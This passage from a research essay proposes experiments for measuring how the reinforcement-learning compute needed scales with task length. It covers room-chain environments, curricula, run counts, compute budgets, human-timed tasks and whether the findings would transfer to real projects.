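The laboratory should train some models from scratch and others from a pretrained model, each with and without a curriculum. These four conditions could follow different laws. An agent that chooses doors at random gets through 25 rooms only once in about 34 million attempts, so training from scratch without a curriculum would probably fail beyond the first few lengths. That condition is still worth including to show whether an exponential that appears there disappears in the others.

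If the experiment uses a pretrained model, the laboratory should report both the total compute and the compute used for training on the rooms alone. If pretraining took 1,000 units in the example above, the total would rise only from 1,001 units for 4 rooms to 1,046 for 1,000 rooms. The total is the compute a developer would need overall, but pretraining makes up so much of it that it would hide almost all of the effect of length.

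The curriculum needs a fixed rule, such as doubling the number of rooms whenever success reaches 80%, and the amount of training must be counted across every stage. Otherwise the exponent could reflect the researchers' choice of schedule. The rule should also lengthen the task itself. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions using text and images, instead raises the number of turns an agent may take. Early in training, agents allowed 75 turns from the start scored about as well as those allowed 25, but their scores then fell even though the training loss kept improving. This supports starting with a low turn limit, but it does not show how much training a longer task requires.

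A laboratory could also use the rooms to test an assumption in Motwani and colleagues' proof that a curriculum keeps the training required from growing exponentially with chain length. Their model assumes that practice on shorter chains does not build the extra reliability needed at the next position. The laboratory could train an agent on rows of 10 rooms and measure its accuracy in the eleventh. If accuracy there improves as much as in the first ten, the curriculum could take larger steps than the model suggests.

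One condition should use a different training algorithm, because a law might come from the algorithm rather than the task. *Agentic ESOpt* uses evolution strategies, which make random changes to a model's parameters and favour those that raise its score. This method does not assign credit to individual actions, so the noise that produced the affine law for digits need not take the same form. In that paper's Sudoku tests, agents trained this way stayed close to the shortest solution. If both algorithms gave the same form of law for the rooms, that would be much better evidence that the law comes from length.

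### How many runs?

The experiment needs 504 runs, covering every combination of seven task lengths, six model sizes, three seeds and four compute budgets, with a separate schedule for each budget. The budgets at each length should span about a 16-fold range around the compute requirement found in a pilot, so that some runs fall short of 50% success and others pass it. For comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, and Porian and colleagues analysed more than 900 runs.

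All four training conditions would take 2,016 runs. Crossing them with every combination of the properties in the table would take far more, so the laboratory should change one property at a time on a smaller grid. Three lengths, two sizes, three seeds and four budgets make 72 runs for each property, or 360 for the five properties other than the number of steps. Tuning, extra seeds and the second algorithm would require more runs. Porian and colleagues found that their tuning runs took about as much compute as a set of runs for fitting a scaling law.

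The compute needed depends mostly on the size of the models. If each of the 504 runs used 10^18 operations, a chip that sustained 3×10^13 operations a second would finish them all in about 4,700 hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used 16,000 GPU-hours for single runs with an 8-billion-parameter language model. At that rate, 504 runs would take 8 million GPU-hours, about twenty times the compute of that whole study. The pretrained conditions therefore need models much smaller than 8 billion parameters.

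Running the environment need not slow the experiment down. A public reimplementation of XLand, much simpler than the original, runs a trillion steps in under 40 hours on eight chips, according to its developers. In that time, an agent could make a billion attempts at a row of 1,000 rooms.

### A second study on human-timed tasks

The rooms would give a law in terms of steps, but Patel asked about hours and months. A second study should therefore use tasks with measured human completion times. It should also use models that a laboratory has trained at several sizes with the same data mixture, ratio of data to model size, and share of compute for reinforcement learning.

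Public model families do not meet these conditions. They offer too few sizes, as Sinha and colleagues found, and the ratio of data to model size can vary within a family, as it did in Llama 3.1. Even researchers who train their own models can end up varying more than size. In the workflow study, models of different sizes came from different generations, used two fine-tuning techniques and were trained on different amounts of data. According to the paper, the study does not isolate the effect of size.

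The models would have to cover a wide range of compute. If the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, a 16-fold range of horizons requires about a 450-fold range of compute. The largest models would account for most of the cost, but a company that already trains smaller versions before a large run could use those.

The tasks also must not get harder as they get longer. The set could include three kinds of work, such as fixing bugs, adding features and analysing data, with ten tasks of each kind at every length. With seven lengths from half an hour to 32 hours, that makes 210 tasks. Having three people complete each one would take about 5,700 hours, or 34 working months, and half of that time would go to the 32-hour tasks. This is expensive, but many of METR's longest tasks have only estimated times, and results on the long tasks decide between the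 rival forms.

Longer tasks may be harder per hour, even when they involve the same kind of work. For example, the last hour of a 32-hour bug fix may be harder than a typical one-hour bug fix. To check, researchers could give a model the first 31 hours of work, done correctly, and measure how often it completes the final hour. If it succeeds as often as on separate one-hour tasks, the long task differs mainly in length. If it succeeds less often, the exponent also reflects the difficulty of learning harder work.

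### Would the law hold for real work?

The main objection to the room experiment is that its controls remove what makes real projects difficult. A month-long project may require the agent to work out what the goal is, learn new skills and notice mistakes without a table of rules to define them. A law found in the experiment, where every step is alike, may therefore not hold for projects whose steps differ.

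The 2021 proposers similarly worried that real applications might not resemble more complex versions of XLand, and that scaling might work differently for them. A commenter was more optimistic and expected a change of data to alter a law's constants but not its exponent, though this claim was about how well models predict text. The same commenter conceded that researchers had no good way to forecast performance on practical tasks, which include month-long projects.

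I think the objection shows that the law's constants would not carry over to real projects. Even between digits and Dota 2, the training needed by a model of the same size differed by a factor of about 2,000. The form of the law is more likely to carry over, because real projects also have delayed rewards, dependent steps and errors that may or may not be reversible, and the experiment measures how each of these affects the training needed. A negative result would carry over more easily than a positive one, because if no formula could predict the training needed for 400 identical rooms, there would be little reason to expect one for 400 hours of varied work.

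A laboratory could answer the objection with a bridging test that makes the tasks more realistic in stages. It could chain real one-hour programming tasks, much as *R-Horizon* does with existing problems, so that each builds on the code from the one before. It would measure the training compute needed for chains of one, two, four and eight tasks. It would then fit a law of the same form as the one found with the rooms, allowing only the constants to differ, and use it to predict the compute for chains of 16 and 32.

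The last stage would compare the 32-task chains with natural projects that take people equally long. Before training on the projects, researchers would estimate how late their feedback arrives and how many of their errors can be repaired, then use the room results to adjust the prediction for the chains. If the prediction held for the chains but failed for the projects, the gap would come from something the chains lack, such as unclear goals or the need for new skills. If it held for both within the stated tolerance, the objection would be much weaker for that kind of work, although a law for programming might still not apply to running a company.
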